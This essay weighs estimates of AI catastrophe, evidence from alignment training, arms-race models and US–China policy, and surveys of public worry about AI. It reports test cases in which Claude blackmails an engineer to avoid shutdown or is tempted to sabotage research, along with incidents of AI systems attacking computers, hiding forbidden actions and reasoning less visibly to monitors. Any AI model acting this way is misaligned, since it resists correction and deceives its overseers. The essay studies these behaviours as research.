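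The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a more precise question: how likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years? If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure is 10 percent. These estimates are closer to *m* than those from most surveys, because *m* also assumes that somebody builds very powerful AI. An estimate without that assumption is lower. For example, someone who sees an 80 percent chance that powerful AI is built this century, and a 25 percent chance overall that it is built and we lose control of it in that time, has an *m* of about 31 percent.

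The choice of outcome matters even more. In a discussion of the summit survey, the researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Someone with these beliefs would answer about 35 percent in a survey about losing control and about 9 percent in a survey about extinction. This could explain some of the gap between AI researchers and safety specialists, although probably not most of it. Several summit attendees also said they weren't sure what "disempowerment" meant. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans were gone but their considered preferences still had a major influence.

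With *B* at 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 0.59 points of extra accident risk for each point of *p* using the median AI researcher's 5 percent, and 0.47 using the median summit attendee's 25 percent. These percentages are rough substitutes for *m*, but the two limits are close enough that the gap between the groups shouldn't lead to very different priorities. At 70 percent the limit is 0.19, so the difficulty of alignment settles the matter only for the minority with the highest estimates.

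The attendees' priorities fit this. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to spend more on the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On misaligned AI, they leaned very slightly towards spending less. Those who expected AI able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 wanted more spending on misalignment, and those who expected it later wanted less. The result is hard to interpret because some attendees were judging how neglected each danger was, so they could think misalignment was the larger danger and still want additional money to go elsewhere. The same critic noted that widely read papers circulated before the meeting had argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that the attendees' own votes had pushed many of those papers to the top.

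### New evidence from alignment training

Some researchers have recently become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that systems trained on huge amounts of human writing understand human values fairly well, which few people expected when the leading systems learned by playing games against themselves. He also argues that AI has improved so smoothly that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it.

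Hubinger accepts some of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that most current systems are "pretty well aligned". He even thought it a close call between the future that one of them, Claude 3 Opus, would want after long reflection and the one a typical human would want. But he remained very worried about later systems.

The best evidence for optimism comes from Amodei's own company. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the blackmail he had described. In their test, Claude reads emails showing that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Two companion tests tempt it to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average.

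The team first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, which only reduced the rate to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1 percent. They then tried conversations less like the test, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, and Claude also did better on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

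These effects are large and spread to situations the training never covered, which is some evidence for a low *m*. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave, because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. If so, the blackmail came from a gap in the training that developers can fill.

In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed almost nobody in the blackmail test after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios. In unfamiliar situations, though, it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models that had the broader training, so a developer who looked only at the test would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

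Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI systems, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found both good and poor generalization and still can't fully explain why some methods carry over so much better than others. But Lindsey had seen another half-year of training and was writing about Anthropic's methods in general, while the earlier work studied one kind of failure in depth. His team also had a reason to stress the problem, since he was explaining why it had changed its research plans. He could point to tests and real incidents, including cases in which Claude and other systems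 attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

AI might do some of the remaining work itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on systems up to 4.7 times larger. All ten faults have public benchmarks, so the agents could check whether a fix had worked. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly for that reason, and because automating work is safer when an objective score can judge it than when a mistake might fool the humans checking it.

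This limit affects nearly all the hopeful evidence. In the advice experiment, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to follow its principles better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The method works because Claude, or a person, can recognise a good answer. If a system were far more capable than its judges, nobody could reliably tell a good answer from one that only looked good. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent AI is unsolved, that they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work at larger scales, and that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

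Stronger systems are also harder to observe. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that no one can test a system in every situation, and that a setting that seemed real to one generation may look obviously artificial to the next. But OpenAI was surprised to find that systems that think a lot about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Systems that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are still informative about today's systems.

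How far this evidence should move someone's estimate depends on what they would have expected to see if alignment were hard. Suppose someone gives equal odds to an easy world, where *m* is 0.1, and a hard world, where it is 0.8, so their overall *m* is 0.45. If results like those in *Teaching Claude Why* are twice as likely in the easy world, *m* should fall to about 0.33. But Hubinger expects the worst problems to appear only in later systems. If he is right, the hard world would produce almost the same results as the easy one at this stage. If the results are only 10% more likely in the easy world, *m* should fall only to about 0.43.

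## Whether attention to rivals makes accidents likelier

If one country hurries to build powerful AI first, its rival has a reason to hurry too, and the formula for weighing *p* against *m* left out that reaction. People who say that attention to rivals causes accidents may mean that competitors skip precautions to win, that talk of a race persuades people to start one, or that fear of a rival defeats safety laws. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

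### A race between two teams

The best-known argument that rivalry lowers safety is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

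A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. The earlier formula valued the worse group's victory at *B*, so enmity is 1 − *B*.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. The follower therefore has two options:

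overtake the leader: worth just under *s* − *d*

let the leader win: worth *s* × (1 − *e*)

Overtaking is worth more whenever *s* × *e* > *d*, or *s* > *d*/*e*, so the leader can keep a safety level of at most *d*/*e* before the follower undercuts it. If *d*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, that at *d*/*e* the follower's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

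The table applies this to a lead of 0.2. The last column uses the paper's formula for the average chance of disaster when the two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Enmity (*e*) | Most safety the leader can keep | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Average chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 19% |

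No team in this model wants a disaster or misjudges the odds. With enmity at 1, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster because more caution would increase the risk. If it raised its safety to 0.3, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.1. Low enmity doesn't remove the danger, since two teams' capabilities are often less than 0.2 apart.

Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in most cases. With enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. Less obviously, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind has to take more risks to stay ahead. When two teams with enmity at 1 have capabilities between 0 and 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, both choose total safety if neither knows any capability,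 even its own. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams know both.

That result is a problem for anyone who also worries about war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each expect to win a war and be willing to fight. Sharing information about AI capabilities could therefore make a war less likely but an accident more likely.

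### Where the model breaks down

In the model, every precaution slows developers down. A reader who discussed it in *AI arms race* objected that developers would take at least some precautions anyway if an AI has to be safe in order to work well. This is true of part of the business. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it ignored instructions, which customers would have noticed. But customers wouldn't notice if a company skipped checking an AI for hidden goals, so competition probably threatens that kind of precaution most.

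In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race in which unsafe developers risk setbacks and punishment. When developers could achieve supremacy soon, those who ignored safety won and left everyone else worse off. When supremacy took a long time, society sometimes did better if developers took more risks, so a rule that helps in a short race can do harm in a long one.

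Other writers disagree about what kind of game the race is. In a 2025 RAND paper, Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put their own survival first and that a race raises the risk of great-power war and loss of control. Those assumptions suggest a more hopeful game, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A treaty with good inspections would easily solve this second game, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties.

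Another reader of the model suggested adding a government regulator. Suppose a rule requires a safety level of at least 0.5 from both teams, with the lead still at 0.2. The follower can no longer go below 0.5, so the leader can go up to almost 0.7 and still win. With enmity at 1, the leader does so, exceeding the required minimum, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 30 percent.

A rule that binds only the leader does much less good. The follower wins with a safety level just under 0.3, so the chance of disaster is about 70 percent. With enmity at 0.5, that is worse than the 60 percent chance without a rule. But if the rule demands no more than *d*/*e*, which is 0.4 in that case, it does not put the leader at a disadvantage, because the leader could have kept to that level of safety anyway. Whether a national safety law lets a rival win therefore depends on how much the law slows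 developers down compared with the size of their lead.

Evidence from real developers is much thinner than the theory. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to leave less time for alignment, divert money from it, encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder. All of this is plausible, but their case is mostly theoretical. The Uber crash doesn't settle the question, because the engineers' motives were unclear. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time for safety while competing closely with each other. Rivalry seems likely to lower safety, but nobody has measured by how much.

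### Whose fear matters

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Some enmity may be justified, though. *China won't win the AI race* sets out an argument that a victory for the Chinese Communist Party would probably make the world more authoritarian, and that with carefully chosen assumptions this justifies racing if countries can't coordinate. The post calls the argument sloppy and questions whether a different winner would make the world any less authoritarian. It adds that people who accept the argument should deeply regret having to race and look for a way out.

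Amodei's warning about democracies that fall behind is a more careful version of the same argument. If he is right, an American who puts *e* at 0.8 is describing the world accurately, and nobody should ask that person to trust Beijing more.

But the inequality in the model contains only the follower's enmity, which is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same value of *e*. The follower decides whether to undercut based on how much it dreads the leader's victory. If the United States is ahead, American fear of China may be fully justified without affecting *d*/*e*, while Chinese fear of America limits how careful American developers can be. People who fear a Chinese victory therefore have a selfish reason to make an American one look tolerable in Beijing. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs would help if it were believed.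 Announcing a quest for "global dominance", as the American government did in its 2025 AI plan, makes an American victory look less tolerable. When two countries are nearly level, or can't tell who is ahead, both countries' fears matter.

Rendall and colleagues also quote the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which amounts to enmity above 1. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves such cases out. Extending the two-team model to cover them suggests that raising enmity above 1 makes no further difference, because the follower has already given up all its precautions. But a country that felt this way might turn to sabotage or war, which the model doesn't include.

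In an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps describes how faster development of general AI could make relations between major powers more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

### Whether China is racing to general AI

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his main reasons. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and China doesn't describe its AI development in these terms. He wrote that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

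Chinese plans mostly suggest that the country is not racing to build AGI. American officials started to worry in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, as a state project to build AGI would require.

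Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke also wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most influential advisers to the Chinese government don't think AGI is imminent, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public funding to match it. One official concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch.

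The spending figures are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese company Zhipu AI raised before and during its stock market launch with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. But these are only two companies, and OpenAI is one of the best-funded in America. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan says more broadly that American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines. On the other side, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Bank of China's announced investment of one trillion yuan and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons.

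Several of these sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and co-wrote both the article in The Wire China and the research paper on which the Transformer article is based. Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work, and two of the three wrote *Against racing to AGI*. But the Transformer article also quotes China specialists at Carnegie, Brookings and Stanford, who have less of a stake in the argument. Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. Public documents such as Five-Year Plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme.

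People who see a real race can reasonably answer that a country can be in one without calling it a race. In a 2026 Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between about five companies and the other between the superpowers. Heads of Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and their best models are only months behind American ones. That puts pressure on American developers whatever the Chinese government intends.

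The other answer is that what China will do matters more than what it is doing now. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese government would "wake up to AGI", so evidence that it isn't racing now can't refute him. That evidence does weaken the case for urgency, and it leaves open the possibility that American actions would prompt China to race. On the evidence available, China is competing hard in AI but hasn't started a state programme to reach AGI first.

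### Whether talk of a race could start one

As early as 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of a race could itself be dangerous, because it might encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the language reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambitions. They asked researchers to look for ways of describing the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation instead.

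There is some evidence that the talk has affected China. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the American government published its plan for AI dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark heard by an American visitor, but it describes how American hawks would weaken Chinese doves.

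American beliefs about a race have probably had more effect through policy than through words. Axios found in January 2025 that every senior Biden official it spoke to on background brought the conversation back to beating China. Biden's administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and kept tightening the rules. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls lead a cornered China to seek leverage, possibly over Taiwan, and China's response leads to more controls. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still get, because China was trying to build its own.

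It is hard to tell how much of this began with rhetoric. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its 2017 AI plan alarmed Americans before most of the speeches about a race. Some of the export controls may also have done more good than harm, as Amodei believes. There is good evidence that each side's actions provoke the other, but much weaker evidence that rhetoric alone does.

Events in autumn 2026 count against the strongest version of the claim, that talk of a race makes cooperation impossible. In mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times,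 *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Yet the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's commerce ministry announced the same day that the two countries had already held their first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The talks went further in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported Bessent's aims for a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI. He wanted the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and warn each other directly about serious incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI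 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced that the two countries would have "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super".

The agreements are thin so far. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, and Bessent said keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Still, two governments that talked openly about competing had started to discuss accidents. A few months earlier, a prize-winning student essay, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), had suggested that an official framework might not emerge under Trump.

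That essay is more persuasive about unofficial contacts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI since 2019 and published a shared glossary of AI terms. At a Beijing meeting in March 2024, researchers from both countries agreed on five red lines that AI developers should not cross, including systems that copy themselves without human control. Private foundations paid for much of this work, so it didn't need either government's approval, and talk of an AI race in Washington didn't stop it.

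### Whether fear of China defeats safety laws

American companies were using China as an argument against regulation before anyone in Washington talked much about AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The Transformer article describes many later examples. In its advice on the government's 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including fewer copyright restrictions on training data. The argument can support opposite policies. To help America win, Anthropic wants to stop China buying advanced chips, while Nvidia wants to sell it more.

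Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. Readers might reasonably expect such an outlet to favour regulation. But the author doesn't spare the foundation, naming it as a funder of RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the organisations that, according to the article, shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race.

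The best-known campaign was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He gave different reasons, saying that the bill singled out the largest models, even for low-risk uses, and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The campaign may have influenced Newsom, but his explanation isn't evidence that fear of China did.

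The argument failed more clearly in Congress in 2025, when Republicans tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Lawfare quotes advertisements for the ban that included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In May 2026 the argument seemed to work. Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand (Lawfare). Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) repeated a report that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had pressed him to stop it. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back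 off AI executive order* (2026) described the outcome as a victory for lobbyists. If so, Trump may have cited China in public but made the decision to please businessmen worried about their profits.

Twelve days later, the White House issued a version of the order after all. The draft had asked companies to hand over models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to press reports collected in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the final order gave the government up to 30 days. The objections therefore delayed the review by less than two weeks and probably shortened it. These cases suggest that fear of China more often weakens safety rules than defeats them, although it may also discourage politicians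 from proposing some rules at all, which is harder to observe.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, criticizes the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it depends on three premises, all of which he thinks are false: that extra speed gives a country a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that winning without safeguards makes a country more secure.

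He disputes the first by pointing out that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly is not worth giving up safety for. But his evidence also supports the other side, because in the race model a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions. If America is only a few months ahead, a law that delays it by a few months matters more.

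The premise about speed is therefore the most important one. If safety rules hardly slow developers down, even a narrow lead can absorb the delay. Abiri's evidence on this comes largely from environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness and some benefits for innovation. Power stations and cars are an imperfect guide to AI, but Alexander's estimate for AI itself was also tiny. That estimate is reasonable for rules like SB 53, which mostly require companies to publish documents, but not for a long pause, which would use up the whole lead.

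Abiri also argues that racing without rules gives enemies dangerous capabilities, because they can copy or steal AI systems. This is a strong point about misuse, even for someone who cares only about beating China, because a country can't gain much security from a model that helps its enemies make biological weapons.

Rules that bind both countries would answer the China argument without disputing its premises. In the race model, a shared safety minimum of 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to about 30 percent without changing who wins. Trump and Xi's joint guardrails could become such a rule if both countries agreed on what counts as a safe model and let each other check.

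## Whether one concern crowds out the other in people's minds

Rules that bind both countries need support from people who worry about accidents as well as about China. In his 2021 Cold Takes post, Karnofsky expected people to drift towards the competition frame for bad reasons. He argued that people get more animated about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about preventing a shared disaster with an impersonal cause, such as sloppy design. Helping a favourite country or company move faster is exciting and often lucrative, while urging caution is seldom either. People also readily fear falling behind a frightening rival, whereas misaligned AI reminds them of *The Terminator*.

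### Which stories hold people's attention

Karnofsky later described how a well-meant warning can backfire, in Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Someone who wants to persuade a friend that building AI too quickly would be dangerous starts by explaining that AI will be powerful, because otherwise the friend won't care. The friend accepts this, decides that the right people had better build it first, and leaves to help them before hearing about the danger. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this in several significant cases, though he wouldn't identify them. He worried most about national security officials, whose culture he thought was particularly obsessed with staying ahead of other countries. His remedy was to explain that AI could harm the people who build it, since that gives nobody a reason to build it first. This may not always work,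 because Altman already took the danger seriously when he proposed in 2015 to build AI before Google did.

Byrnes met a different obstacle. His listeners kept assuming that somebody would order the AI to kill. He thought they already believed very strongly that a person might really use AI to kill, but saw an AI that kills against its makers' wishes as "weird sci-fi stuff". Both men were relying on their own conversations and trying to spread the less familiar message, so they probably noticed their failures more than their successes.

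Surveys give them some support. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reported that participants in a Clearer Thinking study rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which people can cause on purpose, as substantially more worrying than the other 13 issues on the list. Those included superintelligence and the gradual surrender of control to AIs. Answers in people's own words are more mixed. According to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans who considered AI unsafe mainly cited inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and a lack of control and regulation. Inaccurate information is usually a technical failure, so people seem able to grasp technical failure, though they may find the catastrophic kind hard to believe.

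Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. They also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These stories have a victim and a company to blame, which fits Karnofsky's prediction, but they are also closer to people's own experience than extinction is.

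Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy, want to use everyday worries to build demand for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their strategy assumes that concern about one kind of harm can increase concern about another. Crowding out would be the opposite effect, in which hearing one story makes a person care less about the other. A preference for one story doesn't show that this has happened.

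### Experiments on displaced worry

In 2023 many critics complained that talk of extinction was distracting the public from harms that AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second split its 3,000 participants equally between the United States and Britain.

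Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all about either AI as a catastrophic threat, present harms such as bias, or benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

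The headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase could easily be chance.

One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the fact that they were testing dozens of hypotheses, which makes a few chance findings likely. After the adjustment, the probability of seeing such a large drop by chance was 5.1 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. When they repeated the measurement on a larger sample of 4,800 people, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which is too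 little to distinguish from no change, so the earlier drop is weak evidence of distraction.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about present harms, but it can't show what months of coverage would do. Participants could also rate everything as serious, so nobody had to give up one worry to express another. Karnofsky feared the opposite effect, that stories about villains would make people care less about accidents. One of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read only about present harms, some of which are deliberate, such as deepfake pornography, but their article concentrates on the effects of the catastrophe headlines. Their data are public, so another researcher could check whether reading about present harms makes people worry less about catastrophe.

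Narayanan, who had argued that talk of extinction was a distraction, publicly said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before the article came out. He distinguished between distraction in individual opinions and distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and thought neither had happened.

Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising, because a new reason to fear AI rarely makes an old one less frightening. But he made an exception for people who mainly fear that a bad person or nation will win. They often claim that this overrides every other concern, he wrote, and usually assume that developers will be able to make the AI obey. He gave no data, and he was describing committed advocates, who may behave quite differently from people answering an online survey. Yudkowsky's followers do the opposite when they dismiss the question "aligned with whom?" as a quarrel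 over a poisoned banana.

### Telling Americans about an arms race

Dafoe and Baobao Zhang had already run a closer experiment on rivalry, which they reported in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. (GovAI is a research centre on AI policy.) They told every American in the experiment that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some people read nothing more. Others read one of three short news articles:

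- An official of the National Security Council said America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to people to use AI for the good of everyone.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

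On average, people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey weakly agreed both with more military investment to beat China and with cooperating with China. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one policy always came with opposition to the other and 0 would mean no relation. So people's views on military investment barely predicted their views on cooperation. However, only 29 percent of those who wanted cooperation also agreed with more military investment. Some of the low correlation may come from people with no firm view.

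The official's call to stay ahead of China did little to change support for either policy. Of the three articles, only Musk's warning had a clear effect, cutting agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Its readers were also more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. This result deserves some caution because it was the one clear effect in six comparisons, and Hawking's similar warning had none. If it is real, it suggests that a warning about a shared danger can reduce support for competition, while a call to compete doesn't reduce support for cooperation. But the control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't show the effect of that news alone. Musk's article also warned about war, not about a system that its makers couldn't control.

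Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate on various problems. Americans thought cooperation was most likely on making AI systems share human values, the problem closest to accident risk, with an average estimate of 48 percent. They thought it least likely on preventing surveillance that violates privacy, a problem of how governments treat people, at 40 percent.

The strongest evidence that rivalry displaces caution comes from a crude poll by America's New Majority Project, which asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it. At first, 66 percent chose limits and 19 percent chose rapid development. After a one-sided argument about the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, half still chose limits, but support for rapid development rose to 33 percent. There was no control group, so nobody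 can tell how much of the shift came from the argument and how much from people guessing what the pollsters wanted to hear. The poll is undated, appears to be some years old, and comes from an advocacy group that wanted to show the threat could "soften support for restrictions".

### The finite pool of worry

In psychology, the finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that concern about one problem falls as other worries grow more prominent. Elke Weber developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Studies of the 2008 recession seemed to confirm it, because doubts about climate change grew as people's finances got worse.

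The pandemic was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. If people had a finite pool of worry, their concern about the climate should have dropped sharply. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

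Evensen and colleagues also counted words in about 124 million British tweets. The share containing "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent from March to August 2020, yet people believed in the danger about as firmly as before. This is the most useful finding for AI, because it means that a topic can lose public attention without losing public concern.

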